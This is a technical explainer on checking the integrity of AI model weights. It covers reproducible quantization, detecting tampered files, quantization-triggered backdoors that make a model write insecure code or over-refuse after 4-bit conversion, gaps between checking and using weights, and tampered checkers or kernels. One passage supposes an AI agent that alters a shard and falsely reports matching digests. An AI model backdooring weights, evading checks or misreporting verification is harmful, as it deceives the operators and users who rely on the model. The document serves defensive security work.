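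Somebody could check the statement by repeating the conversion from the developer's signed weights with the volunteer's settings. If the resulting file has the same SHA-256 digest, they do not need to trust the volunteer. An operator who repeats the conversion could use their own copy, but their check can also serve everyone else who downloads the volunteer's file. Programmers call this practice reproducible builds, and Liu and Tsai report that over 96 percent of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system give identical bytes when rebuilt.

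It would be simpler for the developer to make and sign the 4-bit file too. But third parties will probably keep making most versions, because users want many sizes and formats. One repository in the preprint has 23 versions of a single small model.

### Why two honest conversions can differ

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models on ordinary computers. In its common 4-bit formats, the converter divides the weights into blocks of 32. It stores a scale s and an offset m for each block, and an integer code q from 0 to 15 for each weight. When the model runs, the software restores each weight w approximately:

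w ≈ s × q + m

The converter has to search for a good scale. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the procedure. The converter starts with a simple estimate and tries slightly different scales. For each one it works out the codes, then the scale and offset that fit those codes best. It keeps the combination with the smallest total error,

error = Σ a × (w − (s × q + m))²

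where a is the importance of each weight. The importance can depend on a calibration file, which holds statistics that someone gathered by running the model on sample text.

Two scales can be almost equally good. Suppose the converter is choosing between scales of 2 and 3 for a block with no offset and only two weights, 2.5 and 6.1, which are equally important.

| Scale | Codes | Restored weights | Error |
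|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 6 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 6 | 0.26 |

The errors are equal, so the smallest rounding difference determines which scale and codes go into the file. In a real conversion, the competing scales are much closer together and the restored weights differ far less, but the stored bytes still differ.

The rounding difference comes from an instruction called fused multiply-add. To compute a × b + c, some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others do both operations together and round once. Both methods are correct, but their results can differ. For example, with three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The fused instruction subtracts 5.60 from the exact product, 5.6088, and gives 0.0088.

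Liu and Tsai converted the same full-precision file on an Apple computer with an arm64 processor and a Linux computer with an x86 processor, using the same release of llama.cpp. Each machine produced the same bytes every time it repeated a conversion. The two machines' files differed in three of the four formats tested, all except an 8-bit format with no scale search. The compiler had used fused multiply-add on the Apple machine but not on the Linux one. When Liu and Tsai turned it off, the files matched in all four formats.

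All the differences were in the weights. This makes the problem harder than in ordinary software, where differences between builds often come from timestamps and folder names that a verifier can strip out. With quantized weights, converters have to use the same arithmetic or record which arithmetic they used.

Agreeing on the setting seems to have almost no effect on the model's quality. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It was 10.744 after conversion with fused multiply-add and 10.750 without, an increase of 0.06 percent that is too small to distinguish from zero. They tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in one format. Another programmer had already reported the discrepancy and proposed the setting for llama.cpp, but the project had not adopted it as of September 2026.

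### What popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai studied the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to find out how many published conversions an outsider could repeat. Two had no weight file, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. For each, they read the header of a representative file and checked whether an outsider could find four things: the full-precision weights, any calibration file, the converter's version, and the converter's build environment. Their Independent Verifiability Rate is the share of repositories that pass this check.

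The rate was 0 out of 198, because none of the repositories recorded the build environment. This result measures disclosure, so the conversions may still be repeatable. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file header could have passed. Publishers could have described it in the model card, the documentation page that accompanies a model, but a search of all 198 cards found none that named the compiler, the processor type or the fused multiply-add setting, though 19 named the llama.cpp release.

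The other inputs were much easier to get. An outsider could obtain both the source weights and any calibration file for 148 of the repositories, or 75 percent. This is an upper bound, because a repository counts if full-precision weights are available for the base model it names, and for a fine-tuned model these may be the weights from before the fine-tuning. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself has to contain the full-precision weights.

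The build environment may also matter for only some of the 198 representative files. Of these, 154 use formats whose scale search is probably sensitive to it. The other 44 fail because the test requires a record of the build environment, although nobody has shown that they need one.

### Rebuilding published files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories, all by the Hugging Face user bartowski. They chose repositories that supplied the full-precision weights and the calibration file and named the llama.cpp release. They attempted one 4-bit and one 8-bit file from each, eight in total.

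With only the information on the model cards, Liu and Tsai could reproduce one of the eight. The cards omitted the recipe, which assigns a format to each tensor (a table of weights within the model). A file labelled 4-bit usually has some tensors in finer formats, and the publisher's choices often differed from the converter's defaults. The cards also omitted whether the converter used fused multiply-add. The table shows the results after Liu and Tsai supplied the publisher's recipe and turned fused multiply-add off.

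| File | Model card only | Both settings, x86 | Both settings, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 2B and 4B, 4-bit | No match | All three match | All three match |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, 8-bit | No match | Both match | One tensor differs in each |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 8-bit | No match | Match | Match |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | Match | Match | Match |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | No match | No match | No match |

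Seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86, and five on arm64. The two extra mismatches on arm64 were harmless because they came from all-zero blocks, for which the two processor types stored different codes that restore to the same weights. A digest comparison would still reject these files, so either the converter needs a rule for storing all-zero blocks or verifiers need to know the processor type.

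Liu and Tsai tried six builds, but none fully reproduced the 4-bit version of the 7B model. The best matched 170 of its 339 tensors. The publisher had used an older release of llama.cpp, which compiles the conversion code for the processor of the machine that builds it, and Liu and Tsai never found the publisher's environment. For files like this one, a mismatch doesn't show whether the publisher was honest.

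More of the missing recipe was public than the model cards suggest, because the header of each finished file lists the format of every tensor. On x86, the newer release does not use fused multiply-add by default either. A verifier could therefore have guessed that the publisher used x86 and reproduced the three 4-bit Qwen3.5 files from public information. Liu and Tsai accept that at least 3 of the 198 representative files are verifiable in this way, and the number could be much higher because they tried to reproduce so few.

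The repositories in the trial all came from one publisher, who discloses more than most. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the study did not attempt a 70-billion-parameter model. An IBM Granite model by the same publisher behaved similarly: 263 of its 363 tensors matched using the card alone, and all of them matched once the recipe was added.

Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the calibration file for the 0.8B model from the sample text the publisher had linked to. None of the file's 186 sets of importance values matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005 percent, but converting the model with the recomputed file changed 141 of the 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to supply the calibration file itself.

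### Whether a close match is good enough

Honest conversions of the same model can differ, so a verifier might accept any file close enough to their own conversion. Sharif's draft standard for model lifecycles includes a check of this kind. The converter signs a record of the errors that quantization introduced in each layer, and verifiers reject the file if those errors are unusually large.

Liu and Tsai measured how well comparing weights can separate honest differences from tampering. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching fused multiply-add on or off changed 0.22 percent of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. If a dishonest converter moves a 4-bit code by one step, the weight typically changes by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much.

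They therefore counted the weights that differed from the verifier's own conversion by more than 0.1 standard deviations. This share ranged from 0.018 to 0.19 percent between honest conversions from different environments. A verifier who does not know the converter's environment has to tolerate the upper end of that range, and so can reliably detect tampering only when it affects about 0.2 percent of the weights. Liu and Tsai also recorded the largest single change, to catch an attacker who makes a few big edits.

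| Tampering | Detected? | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| One-step edits to 0.2 percent or more of the weights, at random | Yes, in every test | Not measured |
| One code moved as far as possible | Yes | Not measured |
| All scales increased by 2 percent | Yes | Perplexity above a million |
| All scales increased by 0.5 percent | No | Perplexity up 0.29 percent |
| Edits to the 0.43 percent of weights where one step is smallest | No | Probably small |
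| Small edits aimed at one token | No | Different answers to two of three prompts |

A threshold of 0.2 percent allows about 2 million random edits in this model. If the same percentage applied to the 70-billion-parameter model, an attacker could hide 140 million edits. The targeted edits are more worrying, though, because random edits are a clumsy way to attack a model.

For these, Liu and Tsai chose a token and slightly changed the row of weights that determines how readily the model produces it. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". It also answered a factual prompt incorrectly, but the edit failed on a third prompt. The attack worked because this row was in a finer 6-bit format, where most one-step changes are smaller than the threshold of 0.1 standard deviations. Liu and Tsai tested the edited row in a full-precision copy of the model and didn't build a complete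 malicious file. Two changed answers are far from a useful backdoor, but they show that a file can pass the statistical comparison and still contain deliberate changes to the model's answers. Liu and Tsai warn that a targeted edit could also pass error limits like those in Sharif's draft.

They conclude that verifiers should require an exact match. If every untampered conversion gives the same bytes, changing even one code anywhere in the file changes the digest. The verifier doesn't have to guess what kind of tampering to look for, and an untampered file never fails. Rebuilding only a random sample of the blocks would take less computation but would easily miss a few targeted edits.

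If converters' arithmetic differed but they used only a few known environments, a verifier could try each one and accept the file if any result matched. This is less practical if the environment wasn't recorded. Liu and Tsai tried it on another model from the older llama.cpp release. Their four builds produced three different results without any tampering, and none matched the published file.

### Weights that turn harmful when quantized

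Even an exact match does not protect users if the attacker prepared the full-precision weights. Egashira and colleagues made models that behaved well at full precision and badly after an honest third party converted them to GGUF. The attack works because many different weights round to the same code. With a scale of 2, for instance, 5.2 and 6.8 are both stored as 3 and decoded as 6. An attacker can train a harmful model, then adjust its full-precision weights until the harmful behaviour disappears, while keeping them close enough to the harmful model's values that quantization mostly restores those values.

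They tried three kinds of harm on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for a popular 4-bit format.

| Measure | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention a planted brand name | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

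At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, so a careful tester might have preferred it. A single attacked model could turn harmful when quantized to any of nine GGUF formats, so the attacker did not have to know which format people would choose. The effects were weaker in some formats.

In the running example, the attacker would have to be the developer or someone who altered the weights before the developer signed them. A stranger could also publish an attacked model under their own name and wait for volunteers to quantize it. In each case the volunteer does nothing wrong, so an independent verifier who repeats the conversion gets the same harmful file, and the digests match.

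Sharif's draft cites this research as a reason for its quantization checks, but describes the result as an "88.7% success rate". The figure is a drop of 88.7 percentage points in the share of code completions without a detected vulnerability, from 100 percent at full precision to 11.3 percent in one quantized format. The draft's error limits probably wouldn't stop the attack. When Egashira and colleagues targeted a single format, they allowed each weight to move only towards its quantized value, which reduces the measured error.

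The operator's best protection is to test the 4-bit file they intend to run, because good test results for the full-precision model may not apply to it. Egashira and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them could restore the original level of code security. The right amount differed between models, and too much made the model worse. Noise would also prevent an exact match unless the converter recorded how to regenerate it.

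It is unclear how easily others can carry out the attack. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and did not get a working attack, but they call the run preliminary, and their model was far smaller than the one in the table.

### What a signed conversion manifest would contain

A third party's 4-bit file would be verifiable only if the person who converted it signed a manifest of everything that determines its bytes. Most of the items in the table below follow from the failures in Liu and Tsai's trial. The last column compares them with the quantization record in the March 2026 version of Sharif's draft.

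| Entry | Why a verifier needs it | In Sharif's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the full-precision weights | To start from the same numbers | Yes |
| Format of every tensor | A label such as "4-bit" does not determine them | Only the overall format |
| Digest of the calibration file, if any | A recomputed file gives different weights | No |
| Converter release, compiler, processor type and fused multiply-add setting | Different rounding can change the stored bytes | Release and a digest of the program |
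| Tokenizer, chat template and other settings | A GGUF file contains them alongside the weights | Not as separate inputs |
| Digest of the finished file | To compare with the verifier's result | Yes |

A digest identifies the conversion program exactly but doesn't show how to build an equivalent one. A verifier with a different type of computer may be unable to run the original and so need that information. Liu and Tsai cite an August 2026 revision of the draft and make the same criticism, that it requires neither the calibration file nor enough detail to recreate the build.

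The manifest also has to connect to the developer's signature. Developers usually publish their weights in a format other than GGUF, so the converter first turns them into a full-precision GGUF file. If the manifest listed only the digest of that intermediate file, a dishonest converter could tamper with the weights before making it, and every later check would still pass. The manifest therefore needs the developer's original digests and the version of the program that made the intermediate file. Liu and Tsai reproduced this first conversion bit for bit for one model.

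Even with the right inputs, a digest of the whole file may not match, because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's path on the converter's disk into the output. Liu and Tsai avoided this by comparing the tensors separately. A standard would need to set a fixed value for this path, or require separate digests for the tensors and the rest of the file.

Someone also has to judge whether the calibration file and recipe are reasonable. A dishonest converter could choose a calibration file that makes the model worse in a particular way and declare it in the manifest. The manifest would then be accurate, and the conversion would match it.

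Most operators would never repeat a conversion themselves, so Liu and Tsai propose that independent rebuilders do it and publish signed results in an append-only log. Operators can then look up a file's digest before using the file. If all honest conversions match, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a tampered file. Parts of this system already exist. The open-source tool ggufpacker records the inputs for the conversions it makes and checks that other machines produce the same bytes. SLSA provenance has general fields that could hold the calibration file and build settings, but nothing yet requires converters to fill them in.

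The trial covered only llama.cpp's conversions, which run on CPUs. Other popular methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use GPUs and may not produce identical bytes each time. For those, Liu and Tsai suggest running the conversion inside a trusted execution environment, so that the hardware can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

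## Where should the check run, and what does it cost?

An operator with a trustworthy reference value still has to decide when to compute the digest. The 140 GB of weights travel from the hub to the operator's disk, then usually through main memory to the GPUs that run the model. A match shows only that the weights were unaltered when the checker read them. Checking later leaves less time for someone to alter them afterwards, but it often means reading the whole model again.

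### The gap between check and use

A check has the weakness programmers call time of check to time of use (TOCTOU) whenever a program might use different bytes from the ones the checker read.

| Where the check runs | What a match covers | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the download | The address or digest the operator asked for | Everything the hub sends, unless the downloader checks it |
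| During the download | The bytes as they arrive | The copy on disk |
| After the download | The copy on disk | The same copy, until the model server reads it |
| At each read from disk | The bytes entering main memory | Main memory and GPU memory |
| In GPU memory | The weights as the GPU holds them | GPU memory |

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, from July 2026, gives examples from KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes. Kubernetes runs programs across groups of machines and starts related programs together in a unit called a pod. In KServe, a program called the storage initializer downloads the model into a folder that the pod's programs can share, then exits before the model server starts.

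Even if the initializer checked every shard, another program in the pod with write access to the folder could alter one before the server loaded it. An administrator who can run commands inside the pod could do the same. KServe gives the model server read-only access to the folder, but this doesn't stop anyone else from writing there.

The gap can last much longer than a single startup. If the model server alone crashes, Kubernetes restarts it without running the initializer again, and the server loads whatever is in the folder, including any shard an intruder altered weeks after the check.

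To avoid repeating checks, the operator could keep a list of models that have already passed. Like a pinned record, the list must identify each model by its digest, as the study points out. But computing the files' current digest normally means reading all 140 GB again, so the list by itself saves little.

### Why the downloader has to check

Many Kubernetes operators already check container images, the packages that programs come in, before a pod starts. An admission controller inspects the pod request and can reject it if an image lacks the right signature. The request can name the image by its digest, which specifies the exact contents the machine should later receive.

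A model on a hub or in cloud storage is usually identified only by its address. The controller could look up the current digest and add it to the request, but the file at that address may change before the download. In the KServe study, Georgii Kliukovkin concludes that only a component on the data path, one that handles the bytes themselves, can link an address to what arrives. In KServe that component is the storage initializer.

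This argument is convincing, and it also applies to container images. The digest in an image request is useful only because the software that downloads the image checks the bytes against it.

Kliukovkin has proposed that the initializer check models against a digest or an OMS signature that the operator specifies. KServe had not adopted the proposal when the study appeared. Kliukovkin both made the proposal and tested its feasibility, but published the test code and raw data so that others can repeat the measurements.

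Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks later, when the model is already on a disk attached to the pod, and prevents the pod from starting if verification fails. The add-on was still alpha software at the time. It checks only pods that carry a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so a pod whose author forgot the label would run an unverified model. Because it reads files already on disk, it also has to make the extra pass that was slow in Kliukovkin's tests.

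### The cost at 140 GB

Kliukovkin ran the tests on a rented Amazon server with 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The storage service that supplied the files ran on the same machine, so variation in internet speed did not affect the results. The files were mostly random data, in sizes that match models of 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. Random data is a fair substitute for real weights because neither the download nor the hash depends on what the bytes mean.

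| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Compute SHA-256 during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Compute SHA-256 after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download changed the time by less than 0.1 percent, because one processor core can compute SHA-256 much faster than this disk could store the data. Hashing the 140 GB afterwards added 53.4 percent, or nearly 20 minutes. The files were far larger than the server's memory, so the machine had to read them all from disk a second time, which takes about 18 minutes at the disk's maximum speed.

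The extra pass over 14 GB added only 7 percent, because much of the data was still in memory from the download. But when the operating system supplies a file from memory, the checker does not test what the disk stored, so a faulty write could go unnoticed until the machine next reads the file from the disk.

A hash computed during the download covers only the bytes as they arrived, so it cannot reveal a later change on disk. Hashing the stored copy afterward is slower but can detect such a change, at least when the machine actually reads the file from the disk. An operator worried mainly about the hub or the network gets nearly all the protection they need from the faster check, provided the initializer does not release the model until the whole file has been checked.

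These percentages apply to a slow disk. The download averaged about 63 MB per second, and a data centre with fast disks and networks could deliver gigabytes per second. A single core might not hash data that quickly, though the operator could hash several of the thirty shards at once on different cores. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check a signature. That time does not grow with the size of the model, but keyless verification may have to wait for an outside service.

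Operators can avoid most downloads by packaging the model as a container image, which Kubernetes keeps on the machine. In the same tests, starting another copy of a 140 GB model took 11.7 seconds from a stored image and 40.7 minutes with a fresh download. The first download of the image took about twice as long as an ordinary one. Reusing a stored image also means relying on an earlier check. The study assumes that the machine and its container software are trustworthy, so it does not cover an intruder who alters the stored copy.

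### Refusing to start after any error

A check fails closed if it treats every error as a failed check. Kliukovkin's proposed enforcing mode does this, so the pod never starts if the digest is wrong, the signature is missing, or the checking program crashes or cannot reach the source of its trusted keys.

The proposal also has a warning mode, which reports a failed check but still starts the model. Kliukovkin intends it as a temporary step for organisations that have many unsigned models in service, and says it offers no integrity guarantee. Teams sharing a group of machines could have different settings, but only the administrators of the whole group could change them, so that a careless team couldn't turn off its own protection.

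If the check fails closed, anyone who can alter one byte of the stored model can stop new copies of the service from starting, although copies already running would continue. Kliukovkin accepts this tradeoff, which is probably right for most operators because an outage is easier to notice than a backdoor. Storing a second copy of the verified release where the same attacker cannot reach it would shorten the outage.

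Ordinary faults will cause outages too. During the tests, the storage initializer exceeded its memory limit while downloading the 140 GB model, and the system kept killing it until Kliukovkin quadrupled the limit. If startup depends on a checking program, the operator has to give that program enough memory to handle the largest model.

### Merkle trees and checks on every read

To compute an ordinary SHA-256 digest, software has to process a file's blocks in order, and checking any one block later means reading the entire file again. With a Merkle tree, the structure behind Sigstore's public log, software can hash the blocks in any order and check one without rereading the whole file.

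Suppose the operator divides the 140 GB into 140,000 blocks of 1 MB. Many processors can hash different blocks in parallel, because no block's digest depends on another's. To check one block, the software hashes it and combines the result with up to 18 stored digests, or 576 bytes, to recompute the root. If the developer changes one block, the software can update the root the same way instead of hashing all 140 GB again.

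Quick updates are useful when a developer retrains a few layers and leaves the rest alone. If training changes every weight slightly, every block needs a new digest and the tree saves no work. The root also differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest and depends on the block size, so the operator needs a trusted root computed in the same way. A normal OMS manifest may not provide one.

Linux can use a Merkle tree to check each block of a file as a program reads it from disk, as the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes. When an administrator turns on protection for a file, the system builds the tree, usually over 4 KB blocks, and makes the file's contents read-only. A program that then tries to read an altered block from disk gets an error. The trees for the example model would take up about 1.1 GB.

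Building the tree requires reading the whole file once. After that, the system can report the digest it is enforcing almost immediately, whatever the file's size. A restarting model server could therefore confirm the digests of all thirty shards before loading them, without reading them an extra time. This would close most of the restart gap in KServe.

An intruder with write access to the folder cannot edit a protected shard, but can delete it and replace it with an ordinary file of the same name. Copies of a protected file are also unprotected. The server therefore has to check that protection is on and that the digest matches the expected one each time it opens a shard. The system does not recheck data already in memory. Some programs try to bypass the system's memory cache for speed, but they have to use ordinary reads for protected files.

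fs-verity also cannot tell whether the file was genuine when the administrator turned it on. If the operator has only the developer's ordinary SHA-256 digests, the safe order is to turn on the protection first and then hash the whole file and compare. If the operator hashed the file first, someone could alter it before the system built the tree, and the system would then faithfully protect the altered version.

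### Hashing in GPU memory

Even if the main processor checks the weights on every disk read, an attacker with access to GPU memory, or to the connection leading to it, could alter them afterwards (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*). That paper and *Sentry*, both from October 2025, propose computing the hash on the GPU.

Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi of Purdue University built and tested Sentry, which hashes model weights after they are loaded into GPU memory. Many small GPU tasks each hash one 8,192-byte block, and further tasks combine the digests into a Merkle root. Software often scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, and copying them into one continuous stretch before hashing would double the memory needed. The fastest version of Sentry instead uses a table of addresses to hash the layers where they are. For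 GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, this took 54 MB of extra memory instead of 8.6 GB.

On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, that version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions to speed up, it was at most about 30 times as fast on the A6000 and 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

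The comparison probably overstates the GPU's advantage. The baseline hashed the model as one continuous stream, which uses little of a 64-core processor. Hashing thirty shards on thirty cores could remove much of that advantage. The largest model tested was also only GPT2-XL, and the example release is about 16 times its size. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL without the GPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that rate, hashing 140 GB would take about seven minutes. This would add little time if it ran during Kliukovkin's 37-minute download, but it would seriously delay loading from a fast local disk.

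Sentry is designed to work with technology that sends data from storage directly to the GPU, bypassing the main processor, which therefore cannot hash the data on the way. The tests used this technology only in a compatibility mode that still passes data through main memory, so they do not show how the full design would perform.

A check in GPU memory comes too late for some attacks, because code hidden in a model file could run during loading, before Sentry computes a digest. Sentry also hashes only the weights, not the chat template or the tokenizer. The operator therefore still needs to check the files before loading them. As with any check, Sentry's result can't be trusted if someone has tampered with the checking program. An intruder could also change the weights in GPU memory after the check.

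Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, wrote programs that compute SHA-256 and SHA-384 on Intel GPUs, using a programming framework that also supports other makers' hardware. They claim that their method cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they give no timings to support this. They estimate that the main processor needs several minutes for 100 GB, but also that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each takes 50 to 100 hours, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. They also promise "sub-millisecond latency per gigabyte", although by their own figures moving a gigabyte to the GPU alone takes about 31 milliseconds.

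The paper's example code does not achieve its main aim either. The code reads the model file and hashes that copy on the GPU, then loads the model from disk again. Someone could alter the file between the two reads, which is the gap the design is supposed to remove. If the caller supplies no signing keys, the code also marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with anything. These faults are in the example rather than the idea, but an operator who copied the code would have little protection.

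Large models complicate GPU hashing further. A 140 GB model does not fit on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, so Spoczynski and Melara describe loading one piece at a time, hashing it and freeing the memory for the next. The machine would have to load those pieces again to run the model, and they could be altered between the check and the second load. Splitting the model across several GPUs avoids this, because each GPU can hash its own part and keep it in memory. The paper describes this arrangement but gives no timings. It relies on a future Intel technology for hardware proof that the GPU performed the check correctly.

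### Why spot checks miss small changes

With a Merkle tree, an operator could save time by checking a random sample of blocks, but the sample has to be very large to catch a small change. The time saved would add up over repeated checks of files already on disk, where every full pass takes another 18 minutes on a disk like Kliukovkin's.

If an attacker has altered one of the 140,000 blocks, a random sample of n blocks includes it with probability n/140,000. For a 95 percent chance of finding it, the operator has to check 133,000 blocks, which saves only 5 percent of the reading. If the attacker has altered k blocks, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

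1 − (1 − n/140,000)^k

so the required sample shrinks quickly as the damage spreads.

| Altered blocks | Blocks to check for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 133,000 |
| 10 | About 36,200 |
| 100 | About 4,100 |
| 1,000 | About 420 |

A small sample is therefore good at catching large mistakes. If the hub sent the wrong release, nearly every block of weights would differ, so checking one or two would probably reveal it. A deliberate attack can change far fewer weights. In Liu and Tsai's experiment on quantized models, changing a single row of weights altered some answers. In a 70-billion-parameter model, a row might contain 8,192 two-byte weights, or 16 KB, which fits inside one block or straddles two.

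Repeated sampling is a slow way to detect a small alteration. An operator who checked a fresh random 1 percent of the blocks every day would need about 300 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered block, and the altered model would be answering customers all that time.

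## What if the checking program has been altered?

On rung 4 of the ladder, the attacker controls the program that computes the digest or the machine that runs it. An altered program can print "match" without opening the file. A stronger hash would not help, because the program never has to compute it. Neither would a signature, because the same program reports whether the signature is valid. Even if the operator asks for the digest instead of a verdict, the altered program can print the right 64 characters for every shard, because the genuine digests are public.

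The operator can test the checking program by changing one byte in a spare copy of a shard and seeing whether the program reports a mismatch. This exposes a program that approves everything, but not one that gives a false result only for the attacker's shard.

Attackers do target checking tools. InfoQ's *Open Source Security Tool Trivy Hit by Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 someone published a malicious release of Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, the attackers used credentials that still worked because their replacement after an earlier breach was incomplete, and they also distributed altered container images and workflow components. The added code stole credentials. Neither account mentions false scan results, but anyone able to insert that code could probably also have changed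 what the scanner reported.

The same problem arises when a suspect runs the check. If an employee who can edit the shards also verifies them each month and emails the result to the security team, the team has only the employee's word that the shards match. The same is true of a deployment script that an intruder could have edited, or an AI agent that manages the operator's servers. An agent that had altered a shard could still report thirty matches, and a careless one could report them without running the command. The check should therefore be run by someone who cannot change the weights, on a machine where the suspect cannot edit the program or its output.

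### What code signing covers

Code signing makes the checker harder to replace, because the operating system refuses to run a program file whose signature fails. The kernel enforces this. It is the core of the operating system and controls memory, disks and every running program. An intruder then needs a trusted signing key or a way around the kernel to substitute a program that always prints "match".

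Code signing can protect the inference program, which runs the model, in the same way. It doesn't protect the weights, because the operating system never runs them. The inference program opens the shards and reads numbers from them, which the operating system treats like opening a photograph. The operating system will therefore let a correctly signed inference program load altered weights. The publisher can build a digest check into the program, and the signature then protects the checking code.

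The operating system's signature check may not protect a checking program written in Python, as many AI tools are. The operating system starts the Python interpreter, which reads the script as data, so a signature on the interpreter doesn't stop someone from editing the script. Linux, the usual system on AI servers, also doesn't normally require signatures on ordinary programs, so the operator has to set this up.

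### Secure boot

An attacker who replaces the kernel can turn off its signature checks. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. When the machine starts, its firmware (the software built into the hardware) checks the signature on the boot loader. The boot loader checks the kernel before starting it, and the kernel can then check other programs. This chain of checks starts with the firmware and its list of trusted keys. On some machines, the processor also checks the firmware against a key fixed in the chip.

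Secure boot checks programs only as they start. If a genuine, signed kernel has a flaw, an intruder may be able to take it over while it is running, and its signature will still be valid. The rollback problem also applies to boot loaders. An old one with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the firmware needs an up-to-date list of versions to reject.

### Thompson's compiler

A signature on the checker shows who published it. An operator who doesn't trust the publisher could read the checker's source code and then compile it into a runnable program. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that this precaution can fail.

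Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described two changes to its C compiler, which was itself written in C. The first made the compiler recognise the source code of the Unix login program and add a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so the second made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. Thompson could then compile the altered compiler once, install it and delete the changes from the source. Every later compiler built with it would contain both changes, and every login program they compiled would accept the secret password, with no trace in any source code.

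The same trick would work on a checker. A corrupted compiler could recognise the source of a SHA-256 program and add code that prints the genuine digest for one altered shard. The operator could read all the source code of the checker and compiler and find nothing wrong. Thompson pointed out that an assembler, a loader or even the processor's microcode could be used in the same way, and that the change would be harder to find at each lower level.

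Many people came to regard the attack as undetectable, until Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a way to detect it. Suppose the operator suspects compiler A, which its makers say they built by having A compile its own source code. The operator takes an unrelated compiler, T, and does the following:

stage 1 = the source of A, compiled by T

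stage 2 = the source of A, compiled by stage 1

The operator then compares stage 2 with A, bit for bit. Stage 1 will not match A, because T translates the same source into different instructions, but it should still behave as the source specifies. It should therefore translate any source into exactly the bytes that an unaltered A would produce. Stage 2 is identical to A if A is unaltered, and differs from it if A contains Thompson's hidden changes and T does not insert the same ones.

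Wheeler gave a formal proof and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, one of the most widely used. Another was a small Lisp compiler that a different researcher had deliberately corrupted to alter a login program, and the comparison exposed the corruption.

To use this method, the operator needs the compiler's source code, and the compiler has to produce the same output every time from the same input. Wheeler found that compilers often failed to reproduce themselves even by their original process, because their makers had not recorded every setting. Liu and Tsai had similar trouble with quantized models. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check the source for malicious code.

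T can contain bugs or even malicious code, as long as neither affects this test. To defeat the method, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the operator might choose, in advance and with the same hidden changes. Wheeler argues that this gives the defender an unusual advantage, and the argument is convincing for anyone who can choose T without announcing it.

A checksum program is easier to test than a compiler because any two correct SHA-256 programs produce the same 64 characters from the same file. Two compilers normally produce different bytes from the same source, which is why the method needs two stages. The operator can hash a shard with two checksum programs, written by different people in different languages, and compare the results directly. If both run on the same machine, however, they get the file's contents from the same kernel.

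### When the kernel supplies the wrong bytes

An ordinary program reads files through the kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel can leave the checker untouched and make the kernel return a clean copy of the shard to the checker and the altered copy to the model server. The checker then correctly computes the SHA-256 digest of the clean copy and reports a match.

In *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005) demonstrated a related attack on programs that check themselves. Such a program may contain hundreds of hidden routines that compute checksums of its instructions in memory. Modern processors distinguish between fetching an instruction to run it and reading the same address as data, and often use a separate lookup table for each. On one type of processor, the researchers altered the Linux kernel so that the same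 address led to an altered page of memory when the processor fetched instructions and to a clean copy on the next page when the program read data. The altered program ran at full speed and all its checksums matched. An attacker who controlled the operating system would not need to find the checking routines.

*Strengthening Software Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code* describes how a program can detect this attack by changing its own instructions as it runs. If the program writes a new instruction and the processor then runs the old one, the write must have gone to a different page from the one in use. This method works well for programs but doesn't help with weights, because the checker and the model server both read weights as data, so there is no mismatch between instructions and data to detect. The altered kernel only has to identify which program is reading the weights, then give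 the original weights to the checker and the altered ones to the server.

### Checks that the kernel makes on every read

The kernel can help protect the checking program from an intruder who can edit the disk but not the kernel itself. Linux has three systems for this.

| System | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| dm-verity | A whole read-only disk or partition | Whoever supplies the trusted digest can change the contents |
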